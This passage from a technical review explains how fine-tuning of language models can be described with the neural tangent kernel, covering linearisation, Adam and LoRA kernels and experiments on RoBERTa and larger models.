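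A pattern has a large eigenvalue if it consists of similar changes on many examples that the kernel links strongly, as a shared answer format could. The eigenvalue is small if the pattern involves different changes on closely linked examples. This could explain why the model Kaplan and colleagues trained learned the question format before the new facts, though they did not measure the eigenvalues.

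The output at any other prompt x changes at the rate η K(x, X) g(t), where X stands for the training prompts and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each of them. Adding up these changes over time gives

z(x, t) = z(x, 0) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηKt)) g(0)

I is the identity matrix, and the formula requires K to have an inverse. After long training the exponential disappears, leaving

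z(x) = z(x, 0) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with α = K⁻¹ g(0)

This is kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training inputs. Here the sum is a correction to the pretrained model's output. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide network, trained to convergence with a squared loss, makes the same predictions as kernel regression with its neural tangent kernel.

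### A calculation with two examples

Suppose prompts A and B each have one output, which starts at 0. The kernel value is 1 between each prompt and itself and 0.5 between the two prompts.

If the model trains only on A, with a target of 1, B's output always moves half as far as A's. When A's output reaches 1, B's is 0.5, whatever the correct output for B would have been.

If the model trains on both prompts, the kernel table has two eigenvectors. The eigenvector (1, 1) represents the shared part of the gaps and has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while (1, −1) represents the difference between them and has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The shared part therefore shrinks at three times the rate of the difference.

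The table follows three runs. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the training time.

| Time | A, trained alone | B, untrained | A and B, both with target 1 | A, with target 1 | B, with target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
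| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When both targets are 1, training on each example also raises the output for the other, so both outputs rise faster than A's does alone. When the targets are 1 and 0, B's output starts at its target of 0 but rises to about 0.19 before returning, because the model learns what the two examples have in common before it learns to tell them apart.

The probabilities of the paraphrases that Ren and Sutherland tracked also rose and then fell, but the model was never trained on them. Here, training on B itself brings B's probability back down.

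The more closely two prompts are linked, the more slowly the model learns to separate them. With a kernel value of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the model learns the difference nineteen times more slowly than the shared part. If A is a dangerous request and B is a harmless one that looks like it, a model could take a long time to learn to refuse one and answer the other. This fits the finding that weakening the link between such prompts reduced over-refusal more than adding harmless look-alikes to the training data.

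### Why cross-entropy has no such formula

Language models train with cross-entropy, and its push on a logit isn't proportional to the distance from a target. The push is the residual, which depends on all the logits at that position through the softmax. Even with a fixed kernel, the equation for a whole run becomes

dz/dt = −η K (softmax(z) − target)

This has no general closed-form solution, but a researcher can still compute the linearised model's path numerically. Lee and colleagues' proof that wide networks follow that path doesn't depend on the choice of loss.

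Late in training, the logits settle at their targets with a squared loss, but with cross-entropy and one correct answer per example they have no finite values to settle at, as in the earlier run with only "Paris." in the data. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that if a linear model can classify every training example correctly, the size of its outputs must grow towards infinity to bring the loss to zero. A linearised language model can usually classify every example correctly, because it is linear in its parameters and has far more of them than a typical fine-tuning set has examples.

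Take one example with two possible answers, and let m be the correct answer's logit minus the wrong one's. If m starts at 0 and its kernel value is 1, then

m + eᵐ = 1 + ηt

m is about 2.2 when ηt is 10, 4.6 when ηt is 100, and 6.9 when ηt is 1,000. Each tenfold increase in ηt adds about 2.3 to m, and m has no upper limit. Under a squared loss with the same kernel, less than 0.01% of the gap would remain when ηt is 10.

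As the logits grow, the parameters can move further from the point where the Taylor approximation is accurate. The theory's usual guarantee is that the kernel during training converges to a fixed one as the network gets wider. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that this holds for regression with a squared loss but fails for classification with cross-entropy. A short fine-tuning run may end before this matters. Soft targets avoid endless logit growth because finite logits can match them.

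### Two conditions for kernel behaviour

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that kernel regression with a pretrained image model's eNTK came within 6 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning on several recognition tasks, which suggested that a fixed kernel might be accurate enough for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues then asked whether the same approach could explain why a language model with over 100 million parameters doesn't overfit a few dozen training examples.

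They define kernel behaviour by two conditions. For any fixed input x and output f,

f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀)

They call the first condition linearisation and the second fixed features. Linearisation concerns a single step, while fixed features compares the gradient at any time in the run with the gradient before fine-tuning. In the two-weight model, a hundred small steps could take both weights from 1 to 2. Each step would satisfy linearisation almost exactly, but the gradient would double by the end.

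When both conditions hold, every step changes the output by approximately −η times the residual times the pretrained model's kernel. The order of the training examples and the number of steps still matter, but the kernel's measure of similarity between examples stays the same throughout training.

### A kernel for early Adam training

Most developers fine-tune with Adam, which divides its running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. Early in training with a small learning rate, each parameter's gradient changes little from step to step, so this ratio is close to +1 or −1. Adam then approximates SignGD, a simpler method that moves every parameter by the same distance and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction.

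Malladi and colleagues derived the matching kernel for a step on input u and its effect on input o:

K_sign(o, u) = ∇f(o; θ₀) · sign(∇f(u; θ₀))

A step changes the output at o by −η times the sign of the residual times this kernel. Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients (2, 0.01) at u and (0.1, 1) at o. The ordinary kernel is 2 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.21. For a SignGD step on u, the kernel at o is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The second parameter hardly affects u, but it moves as far as the first and strongly affects o. So Adam can cause strong spillover through parameters that matter little for the training example.

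The sign-based kernel isn't symmetric either. A step on o has a kernel value of 2.01 at u, almost twice the value at o for a step on u. The formula uses only the sign of the residual, so a step on a nearly learned example can move the parameters as far as a step on a new one, unless the learning rate falls.

Fine-tuning with SignGD gave similar accuracy to fine-tuning with Adam on many tasks, and higher accuracy on several. On SST-2, a sentiment task, SignGD reached 87.6% and Adam 88.3% with 16 training examples per class. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, SignGD reached 85.4% and Adam 79.6%. These results support using SignGD as a simplified version of Adam, but they don't show that the two methods follow the same path during training.

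Malladi and colleagues cite work by Littwin and Yang (2023) showing that a kernel can't describe Adam training in every case. It fails, for example, late in a run with large batches. The derivation also treats the model as having a single output, but in SFT the gradient sums contributions from the whole vocabulary, and the signs of those contributions don't always determine the sign of the sum.

### Why a prompt might lead to kernel behaviour

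The traditional way to fine-tune a language model for classification is to add a new output layer for the classes. A newer way makes the task resemble pretraining. To classify a review, a developer can append "It was ___" and compare the model's logits for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The pretrained model can often classify reviews quite well this way without any fine-tuning.

The two-weight model shows why a good start matters. If the residual is G, a gradient step changes both weights by −ηG, and the output changes by

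−2ηG + η²G²

The first term is the linearised model's prediction, and the second is its error. If the residual shrinks tenfold, the first term also shrinks tenfold, but the error shrinks a hundredfold. A model that needs only a small correction therefore stays closer to its linearised version.

Malladi and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They call a task natural if the pretrained network's residual on every example, before any fine-tuning, approaches zero as the network becomes infinitely wide. Under further technical conditions, fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour with either plain gradient descent or SignGD. The conditions mainly require that the outputs stay bounded as the width grows and that training can still change them. The result covers most common architectures, including transformers. A task isn't natural in this sense if the network has a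 new, randomly initialised output layer, because its initial errors are then large at any width.

The theorem describes a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show that real tasks are natural. The researchers roughly checked this by comparing RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks, without fine-tuning either model. The average size of the residual should be lower in the wider model, but it fell on only four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. On SST-2 it was 0.32 in both models, which is far from zero. These results give the assumption little support, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width because RoBERTa-large is also deeper.

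### The tests on RoBERTa

All the main experiments used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters and was pretrained to fill in blanks. The 14 tasks included classifying sentiment, news topics and types of question, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, Malladi and colleagues drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They fine-tuned the model with plain gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, then fitted a kernel predictor to the same examples.

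The kernel predictor added its correction to the pretrained model's output, as in the kernel regression formula. However, the researchers fitted the weights αᵢ for the ordinary kernel with a regularised logistic loss instead of calculating them from the squared-loss formula. They used separate validation examples to choose the regularisation strength and the scale of the pretrained output.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the tasks, using SGD and the ordinary kernel.

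| Task | Before training | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR (sentiment) | 71.9 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 53.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| SNLI (the same, with three classes) | 49.8 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
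| TREC (type of question) | 27.4 | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the kernel predictor gained 9.3 points, compared with 10.0 for fine-tuning. On TREC, it gained 28.6 points, compared with 52.9 for fine-tuning. The pretrained model's features were therefore useful for TREC too, but fine-tuning produced a better predictor.

A kernel predictor can match fine-tuning's accuracy without describing what happens during fine-tuning, so the researchers also tested the two conditions, linearisation and fixed features. To test linearisation, they put the fine-tuned parameters into the Taylor approximation and measured its accuracy. To test fixed features, they computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning and compared the entries. The average relative difference was 0.39 on SST-2 with 16 examples per class, and 2.87 on TREC.

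To count as showing kernel behaviour, a task had to pass three tests:

- The kernel predictor had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
- The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative difference between the kernels had to be less than 2.0.

The kernel predictor consistently passed the first test on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behaviour. AG News, a task that involves classifying news by topic, shows why the other two tests matter. With Adam and 16 examples per class, fine-tuning scored 84.0% and the sign-based kernel 83.6%, but the linearised model failed. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task with kernel behaviour, but the rate with the best validation score was larger and led to more complex changes.

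### How close the approximation was

The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers, which vary a lot among the tasks that pass. With Adam and 64 examples per class, the linearised model recovered 9.6 of the 10.3 points that fine-tuning gained on SST-2. On SST-5, which has five levels of sentiment, it recovered only 10.3 of 15.9 points, still enough to pass on average. On MNLI, a three-class sentence task, with 16 examples per class, it scored 43.6%, below the 48.1% of the model before training, while fine-tuning reached 56.8%.

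The limit of 2.0 for the kernel is also generous. If the difference is relative to the value before fine-tuning, an entry could triple and still be within the limit. Many tasks were well below it, but an average of 0.39 is a substantial change for features the theory treats as fixed.

Both accuracy tests could also miss large errors in the linearised model's outputs. If the true logit difference between "great" and "terrible" is 6 and the linearised model predicts 1, both models choose "great", but with probabilities of 99.8% and 73%. Predicting log-probabilities, as in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, would require a considerably better approximation than these tests do.

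### How much the prompt mattered

The prompt had a larger effect on the kernel predictor than on fine-tuning. The table compares three versions of SST-2 with 16 examples per class.

| Version | Fine-tuned with SGD | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| "It was" and a blank after the text | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Only a blank after the text | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| New output layer, no prompt | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Removing "It was" lowered the fine-tuned model's score by less than one point but lowered the kernel predictor's by ten. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning can adapt the model's features to an awkward input, while the kernel predictor has to use them as they are.

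TREC's prompt was just a blank and a colon before the question, with the blank to be filled by answers such as "Location" and "Number". Malladi and colleagues suggest that this gives the model too little indication of the task. In line with this, the TREC kernel did slightly better with a new output layer than with the prompt (58.7% against 56.0%). Malladi and colleagues give similar explanations for the other tasks that consistently lacked kernel behaviour. On MNLI and SNLI, for example, placing "Maybe" between the two sentences often makes the text ungrammatical.

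These explanations came after the results, and the tasks differ in more than the prompt. TREC has six classes, and the model started at 27.4% accuracy on it, so fine-tuning had much more to change than on SST-2. But starting accuracy doesn't explain everything. The kernel predictor nearly matched fine-tuning on RTE, where the model began close to chance, but fell far behind on SNLI, where the model began well above chance. The researchers call the behaviour of these sentence-pair tasks a mystery.

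The researchers also note that their experiments cover only classification with few examples, a single model and particular prompts, because the kernel takes a lot of computation, and that their theory for Adam applies only to early training. These tasks differ greatly from ordinary SFT. A classification task compares a few label words at one position, while an SFT answer may have hundreds of positions, each with a choice from the whole vocabulary. The theorem does apply to models that continue text, but the researchers didn't test one.

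Some later papers state the result more broadly. Simon and colleagues, for example, cite it and Ren and Sutherland's work as evidence that language model fine-tuning is close to linear. But Ren and Sutherland's one-step formula uses the current kernel at each step, so it doesn't require a fixed kernel. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out that linearisation didn't appear on every task in the 2023 experiments. They propose penalising the squared distance from the pretrained parameters, which keeps the model closer to its linearised version, though too strong a penalty can limit what the model learns.

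### What the kernel says about LoRA

LoRA often performs about as well as full fine-tuning, and Malladi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the kernel. LoRA replaces a layer's output Wx with Wx + BAx, where W stays frozen, A starts with random entries and B starts at zero. Changing A has no effect while B is zero, so only B contributes to the initial kernel.

For two inputs i and j, let xᵢ and xⱼ be the vectors entering the layer and dᵢ and dⱼ the gradients of the model's output with respect to the layer's output. The layer's contribution to the kernel is

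Full fine-tuning: (dᵢ · dⱼ) (xᵢ · xⱼ)

LoRA: (dᵢ · dⱼ) (Axᵢ · Axⱼ)

The only difference is that LoRA first multiplies the input vectors by A, which randomly projects them into a lower-dimensional space. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection approximately preserves inner products if it keeps enough dimensions and A has a suitable scale. LoRA and full fine-tuning then have nearly the same kernel, so if full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, LoRA should follow almost the same path during training.

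The number of dimensions that LoRA keeps is its rank. For N training examples and an error of at most ε in each kernel entry, the proof asks for a rank of about

20 log N / ε²

when the vectors have length at most 1. With 32 examples and an error of 0.5, that is about 277. The experiments used a rank of 8, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. At rank 8, the squared length of a projected vector typically differs from the original by about 50%. Errors in different layers are independent and may partly cancel, which could help explain why LoRA works at much lower ranks than the proof requires.

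The researchers compared the two methods on six tasks, using SGD. The table shows three of them with 64 examples per class.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full kernel | LoRA kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.5 |

The scores are close, as the theory predicts, but the table doesn't compare the kernels entry by entry. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on QNLI, which didn't show kernel behaviour, so the kernel can't fully explain LoRA's success.

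The argument applies only to the layers that have LoRA matrices, so a frozen output matrix still contributes nothing to the kernel. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train LoRA with Adam. Even so, new versions of LoRA build on the linear approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), for example, cites experiments that support the approximation in pretrained language models and uses it to design LoRA updates that match the outputs of full fine-tuning.

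## When the linear description holds and when it fails

The claim that fine-tuning is nearly linear can mean that one small step changes the logits by about as much as the first-order formula predicts. It can also mean that the ranking of influences stays stable, so the prompts that a training example affects most at the start are still the ones it affects most later. In its strongest sense, it means that the linearised model, with the kernel fixed at its pretrained value, describes the whole run.

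| Claim | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| One small step is nearly linear | The rule for which tokens rise and fall; the decomposition into residual, kernel and current prediction; TracIn when it follows every step |
| The ranking of influences is stable | The explanation of answer curves over several epochs by pull-up and push-down; CHES scores computed before training; the account of how refusals spread |
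| The whole run follows a fixed kernel | The kernel regression formula; learning speeds given by eigenvalues; the argument that LoRA follows almost the same path as full fine-tuning |

Some results hold even if these claims are false. The distribution that minimises the loss depends only on the loss and the data, and a measured log-probability curve is still correct if the explanation for it is wrong.

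One of these claims can fail while another holds, even in the two-weight model from the previous section. Suppose its output for an input x is now abx, with both weights again starting at 1. The kernel between inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)xx′. Training on x = 1 with a target of 4 raises both weights to 2, which quadruples every kernel value, so the kernel isn't fixed over the whole run. But each step still moves the output at x′ = 2 four times as far as the output at x′ = 0.5, so the ranking of inputs by how far their outputs move never changes. With a squared loss and very small steps, the linearised model follows the same path as the real one but takes twice as long to get from an output of 1 to 3.

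### A single step

Because the first-order formula ignores terms of order η², doubling the learning rate doubles the predicted change in a single step but roughly quadruples the error. Over a run of fixed total length (learning rate times number of steps), halving the learning rate roughly halves the accumulated error if the researcher recomputes the kernel at every step. If the researcher keeps using the pretrained kernel instead, smaller steps don't remove the error, because the actual kernel still changes during training. In the tiny model, it quadruples however small the steps are.

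Fairly good evidence supports one-step linearity, including the close match that Zhang and colleagues found in their distillation experiments. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), which tracks changes in the loss from one checkpoint to the next, reports that the second-order term had limited impact on individual data points.

### Does the ranking stay the same?

Ren and Sutherland state the stable ranking as the central assumption of their analysis. They note that a fixed kernel would guarantee it but isn't necessary.

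Ren and Sutherland checked the assumption on MNIST by following the kernel for about 1,000 epochs. The influences were erratic for roughly the first 30 epochs. After that, the kernel's size still changed a lot, but the ranking of the digits by influence was fairly stable. The kernel changed much less late in training than at the beginning, and they compared the last 200 epochs to fine-tuning.

That comparison favors the linear description. Late in an ordinary run, the residuals are small and the parameters hardly move, so the kernel should change little, whereas fine-tuning on new data can start with large residuals. The same caution applies to *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), which tracked the kernel between ten training points while a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs. The kernel looked virtually identical from epoch 219 onwards, but this was a single training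 run with no switch to a new task.

For language models, Ren and Sutherland had to rely on their lower bound on the kernel's size. The norm of a product of matrices can't exceed the product of their norms, so to first order

‖Δ log p(o)‖² / (‖A(o)‖² ‖G(u)‖²) ≤ η² ‖K(o, u)‖²

Everything on the left comes from the model's output probabilities. For example, ‖A(o)‖² equals V − 2 + V Σ p², where V is the vocabulary size and Σ p² is the sum of the squared token probabilities at o. They also tracked the average change in log-probability, which gives the direction of the influence. They describe both measures as relatively stable during SFT and DPO.

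A stable lower bound is weaker evidence than a stable kernel. If two kernels have norms of 10 and 5, their lower bounds could be 2 and 4, which reverses the ranking. The bound also depends on how the residual lines up with the kernel. The ranking probably wasn't completely constant, since the bound for the influence of ordinary text on shuffled words was especially large near the end of fine-tuning.

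### A kernel that grows but keeps its direction

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made more direct measurements in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to classify the sentiment of financial news. To compare the kernel during training with the kernel at the start, they treated each kernel table as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine between the two lists. The cosine stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's magnitude changed.

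A cosine of exactly 1 would mean that the kernel only grew or shrank, as in the tiny model. Training would then follow the fixed-kernel path at a different speed. Wang and colleagues prove that if the cosine is at least 1 − ε, the remaining disturbance is at most

√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

times the product of the initial kernel's norm, the learning rate and the norm of the loss gradient. At a cosine of 0.99, this fraction is about 14%.

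A small change in the kernel can matter for what the model learns slowly. In the earlier example of two prompts with a kernel value of 0.9 between them, the eigenvalue for learning the difference is 0.1. If the kernel value falls to 0.7, that eigenvalue rises to 0.3, so the model learns to tell the prompts apart three times as fast, even though the cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.993. A developer who wants to know how soon a model will separate dangerous requests from harmless look-alikes would need a more precise measure than the cosine.

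Wang and colleagues also reduce the kernel to one number for each pair of inputs, so their check can't detect a change in how strongly a push on one token affects another.

One study used kernel values computed before the main training run to choose training data. For each domain, it started with 1,000 examples and added 9,000 selected from a general collection of 1.8 million. Llama's average score across eight tasks was 68.7 after three epochs on the domain examples alone, 69.5 after thirty epochs and 76.6 after three epochs with the added data. Much of the gain didn't depend on the kernel, though. The table compares the kernel with a simpler method that chose examples by the similarity of the model's internal vectors.

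| Task | Vector similarity only | With the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MMLU-Med) | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Contract clauses (ContractNLI) | 64.6 | 70.6 |
| Depression diagnosis (RSDD) | 94.3 | 96.5 |

The kernel helped on all four tasks, but the improvement was clear on only one or two. This suggests that the initial kernel contains useful information about later training. A comparison with a kernel recomputed during the run would show how much worse the selection is when the kernel is assumed to stay stable.

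### Forcing a run to stay close to linear

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the model's parameters, θ₀ is their pretrained values, and λ sets the penalty's strength. After each gradient step, the penalty pulls the parameters part of the way back towards θ₀. In the version they use, the pull applies only when, to first order, moving back wouldn't increase the ordinary loss.

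Their theory assumes a squared loss and plain gradient descent. Let E be the size of the pretrained model's error, L a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the parameters move, and M a similar limit for the gradients. With a constant penalty, after training time t,

distance from the pretrained parameters ≤ 2LE (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

gap between the real and linearised outputs ≤ 2L²E (4ME/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ)

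The limit on the distance grows in proportion to t without a penalty, but a penalty keeps it at or below 2LE/λ. The table gives the limit on the gap when L, M and E all equal 1.

| Penalty λ | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in the limit) | 0.04 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 22 |

The penalty slightly raises the limit at first and greatly lowers it later. But the limit still grows with time, so it doesn't prove that a long run stays close to linear. The limit grows partly because the linearised model in the proof has no penalty, so a very strong penalty holds the real model near its starting point while the linearised model keeps learning.

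The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the model from the earlier kernel tests, using LoRA with a rank of 8. They used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam, so they test whether the idea works outside the theory's assumptions. The tasks in the table are SST-2 and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. "Divergence" is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linearised models' predictions.

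| Penalty λ | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: divergence | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: divergence | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 0.18 | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.2% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |

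A penalty of 10 barely lowered accuracy, while a penalty of 50 lowered it by about 2 points on SST-2 and 5 on CoLA. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that moderate penalties do little harm because good solutions already exist close to the pretrained model.

The penalty limited the distance much more than the divergence. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance by 87% but the divergence by only 20%. If the divergence is an average per example, a divergence of 0.43 is about the difference between predicting "positive" with 93% confidence and with 50%. So even the penalised models weren't very close to their linearised versions, and these numbers don't support the broad claim in the paper's title, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*.

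### Predicting performance from the kernel's eigenvalues

If the linearised model is accurate, the kernel's eigenvalues should help predict, before fine-tuning starts, how well it will go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested this with the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest after adding a small constant to both. They computed it from 32 training examples per task. For Yelp, a set of customer reviews, this took about four minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for fine-tuning.

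The table shows the results when they trained one type of attention matrix in three layers.

| Task | Condition number before training | Accuracy after 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6% |
| Yelp | 39 | 88.2% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 89.5% |

Tasks with a lower condition number had higher accuracy, but four tasks are too few to separate the kernel's effect from other differences between the tasks. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which weights to train on a given task. On Yelp, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across four choices of weights, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues think the added constant should change with the number and type of trained weights.

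The pattern held on three tasks for GPT-2, a small model that continues text. For OPT-125M, another small model of this kind, IMDb had the lowest condition number, but Yelp had the highest accuracy, by 12 points.

Their theorem gives the correlation little support. The largest eigenvalue sets a lower limit on the training error, and the smallest sets an upper limit. The smallest was almost always close to zero, which makes the upper limit no better than the error of a model that always outputs zero.

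### When the features change

Fine-tuning can't change the features if it trains only the output matrix. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses this idealised case, in which the logits are exactly linear in the trained parameters and the kernel is the same at every step.

Training the lower layers changes the context vectors and therefore the kernel. Suppose two prompts have the context vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their inner product is zero, so a step on one prompt that changes only the output matrix has no effect on the other. Suppose the model is then trained, including its lower layers, to give the same answer to both prompts. If each vector moves a distance of 0.5 in the direction (1, 1), they become about (1.35, 0.35) and (0.35, 1.35), with an inner product of 0.96. The same kind of step on one prompt now affects the other, which the pretrained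 kernel would not have predicted.

Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel stays nearly fixed and "rich" when the features change. Simon and colleagues list this contrast among the useful simplifying limits in deep learning theory. Real fine-tuning falls between the two. Longer training gives the features more time to change, and a larger learning rate can move the parameters further from the region where the Taylor approximation is accurate. Malladi and colleagues suspected that this happened on AG News.

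In 2022, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole image model could distort its pretrained features. Compared with training only a new output layer, full fine-tuning gave better results on images like those in the training set but worse results on images from a different distribution. The distortion arises because the new output layer starts with random weights, so the early steps adapt the lower layers to an arbitrary target. Training the output layer first and then the whole network reduced the problem.

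In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, both by ordinary fine-tuning and by training its linearised version directly. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate on individual tasks, so the changes to the features were useful. The linearised models did better when the researchers added together the parameter changes from several tasks.

Developers can also change features on purpose, as in the contrastive training that reduced over-refusal.

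### Tests on larger generative models

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) presents a proof that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide transformers that start from pretrained weights. Such a proof doesn't show that any particular model is wide enough.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured the error of the Taylor approximation in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On SST-2, the error was 0.008 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B, but less than 0.001 for Llama-2-13B and CodeLlama-34B. The larger models' smaller errors fit the theory, although the models differ in more than size. Whether an error is small also depends on how much fine-tuning changed the output, since an error of 0.01 is small compared with a change of 1 but large compared with a change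 of 0.02.

Predicting the outcome of a run is a more demanding test of a first-order model. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which facts a model would forget. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts, using LoRA and 40 steps of stochastic gradient descent (80 in one study). In each setting, they tracked 64 older facts that the model mostly knew. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely of three alternatives, fell below zero.

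The first-order model was built by comparing a reference run with repeat runs that used the same batches but started from parameters nudged slightly in one of eight directions. The measured effect of each nudge on the margins was then used to predict the effects of new combinations of nudges.

The predictions were very accurate, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998 in all six models. In three further runs with learning rates four to six times higher, the correlations were still between 0.939 and 0.995. However, these results show linearity around the path of a known run, and the kernel can change along that path without making the predictions wrong.

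Whether the effects stayed proportional to the size of the nudge also depended on the optimiser. They did throughout the run under plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps under Adam.

Despite these correlations, five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed in Su and Zhang's experiments. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the first-order model. They also prove that local measurements can't determine what happens further away, because two systems can agree perfectly near the starting point, including in all derivatives up to any chosen order, and still give very different probabilities of forgetting.

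### Which facts are safe to predict

Su and Zhang had more success with a narrower question. They calculated an upper limit on the probability that a fact's margin would reach a boundary just above zero, and certified the fact as safe if the limit was below 5%. The calculation uses two quantities that they measured before the test runs:

- a, the smallest distance between the fact's margin and the boundary during the reference run
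- R, a limit on how far changes in the model's responses to nudges during the run could shift the predicted margin

If the responses stayed constant, R would be zero. The table pools results from 112 settings, with 24 or 32 test runs in each. It covers only facts the model kept throughout the reference run. A failure means the model forgot a certified fact significantly more often than the limit allowed.

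| Facts certified | Share of facts | Settings with a failure | Times forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a limit that sets R to zero | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 |
| Using the full limit, which includes R | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Every fact with R less than a | 31.0% | 0 | 0 of 44,976 |

The simpler limit failed on 34 facts, all with R at least as large as a. On those facts, the final margins varied across test runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount, compared with 1.6 times for facts with R less than a. The first-order model therefore failed where the language model's responses had changed most relative to the available margin. A large R indicates only a risk of failure, since most facts with R above a survived every run.

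Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing part of the data, then tested it in 43 new settings. The full limit held in all of them. The simpler limit failed on only three facts in these settings, all with R ≥ a, so most of the evidence about where it fails comes from the earlier data.

The predictions also take a lot of compute. The measurements needed to predict a 40-step fine-tuning run use about as much compute as 38 such runs, and those for an 80-step run use about as much as 68. A developer could get similar assurance that the model will retain a fact by repeating the fine-tuning 59 times and finding that the model never forgot it. For 80-step runs, this takes less compute than the measurements.

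## How fine-tuning shifts a whole behaviour and how later training reverses it

A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests usually cares more about the total probability of all refusals than about whether a refusal begins with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) extends Ren and Sutherland's one-step formula from single answers to sets of answers, such as all refusals.

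### The probability of a behaviour

Let B be the probability, averaged over prompts, that the model's answer belongs to the chosen set, such as the set of all refusals. Researchers can estimate B by sampling answers and using a judge model to find the share that belong to the set. This works even when each specific refusal is extremely unlikely.

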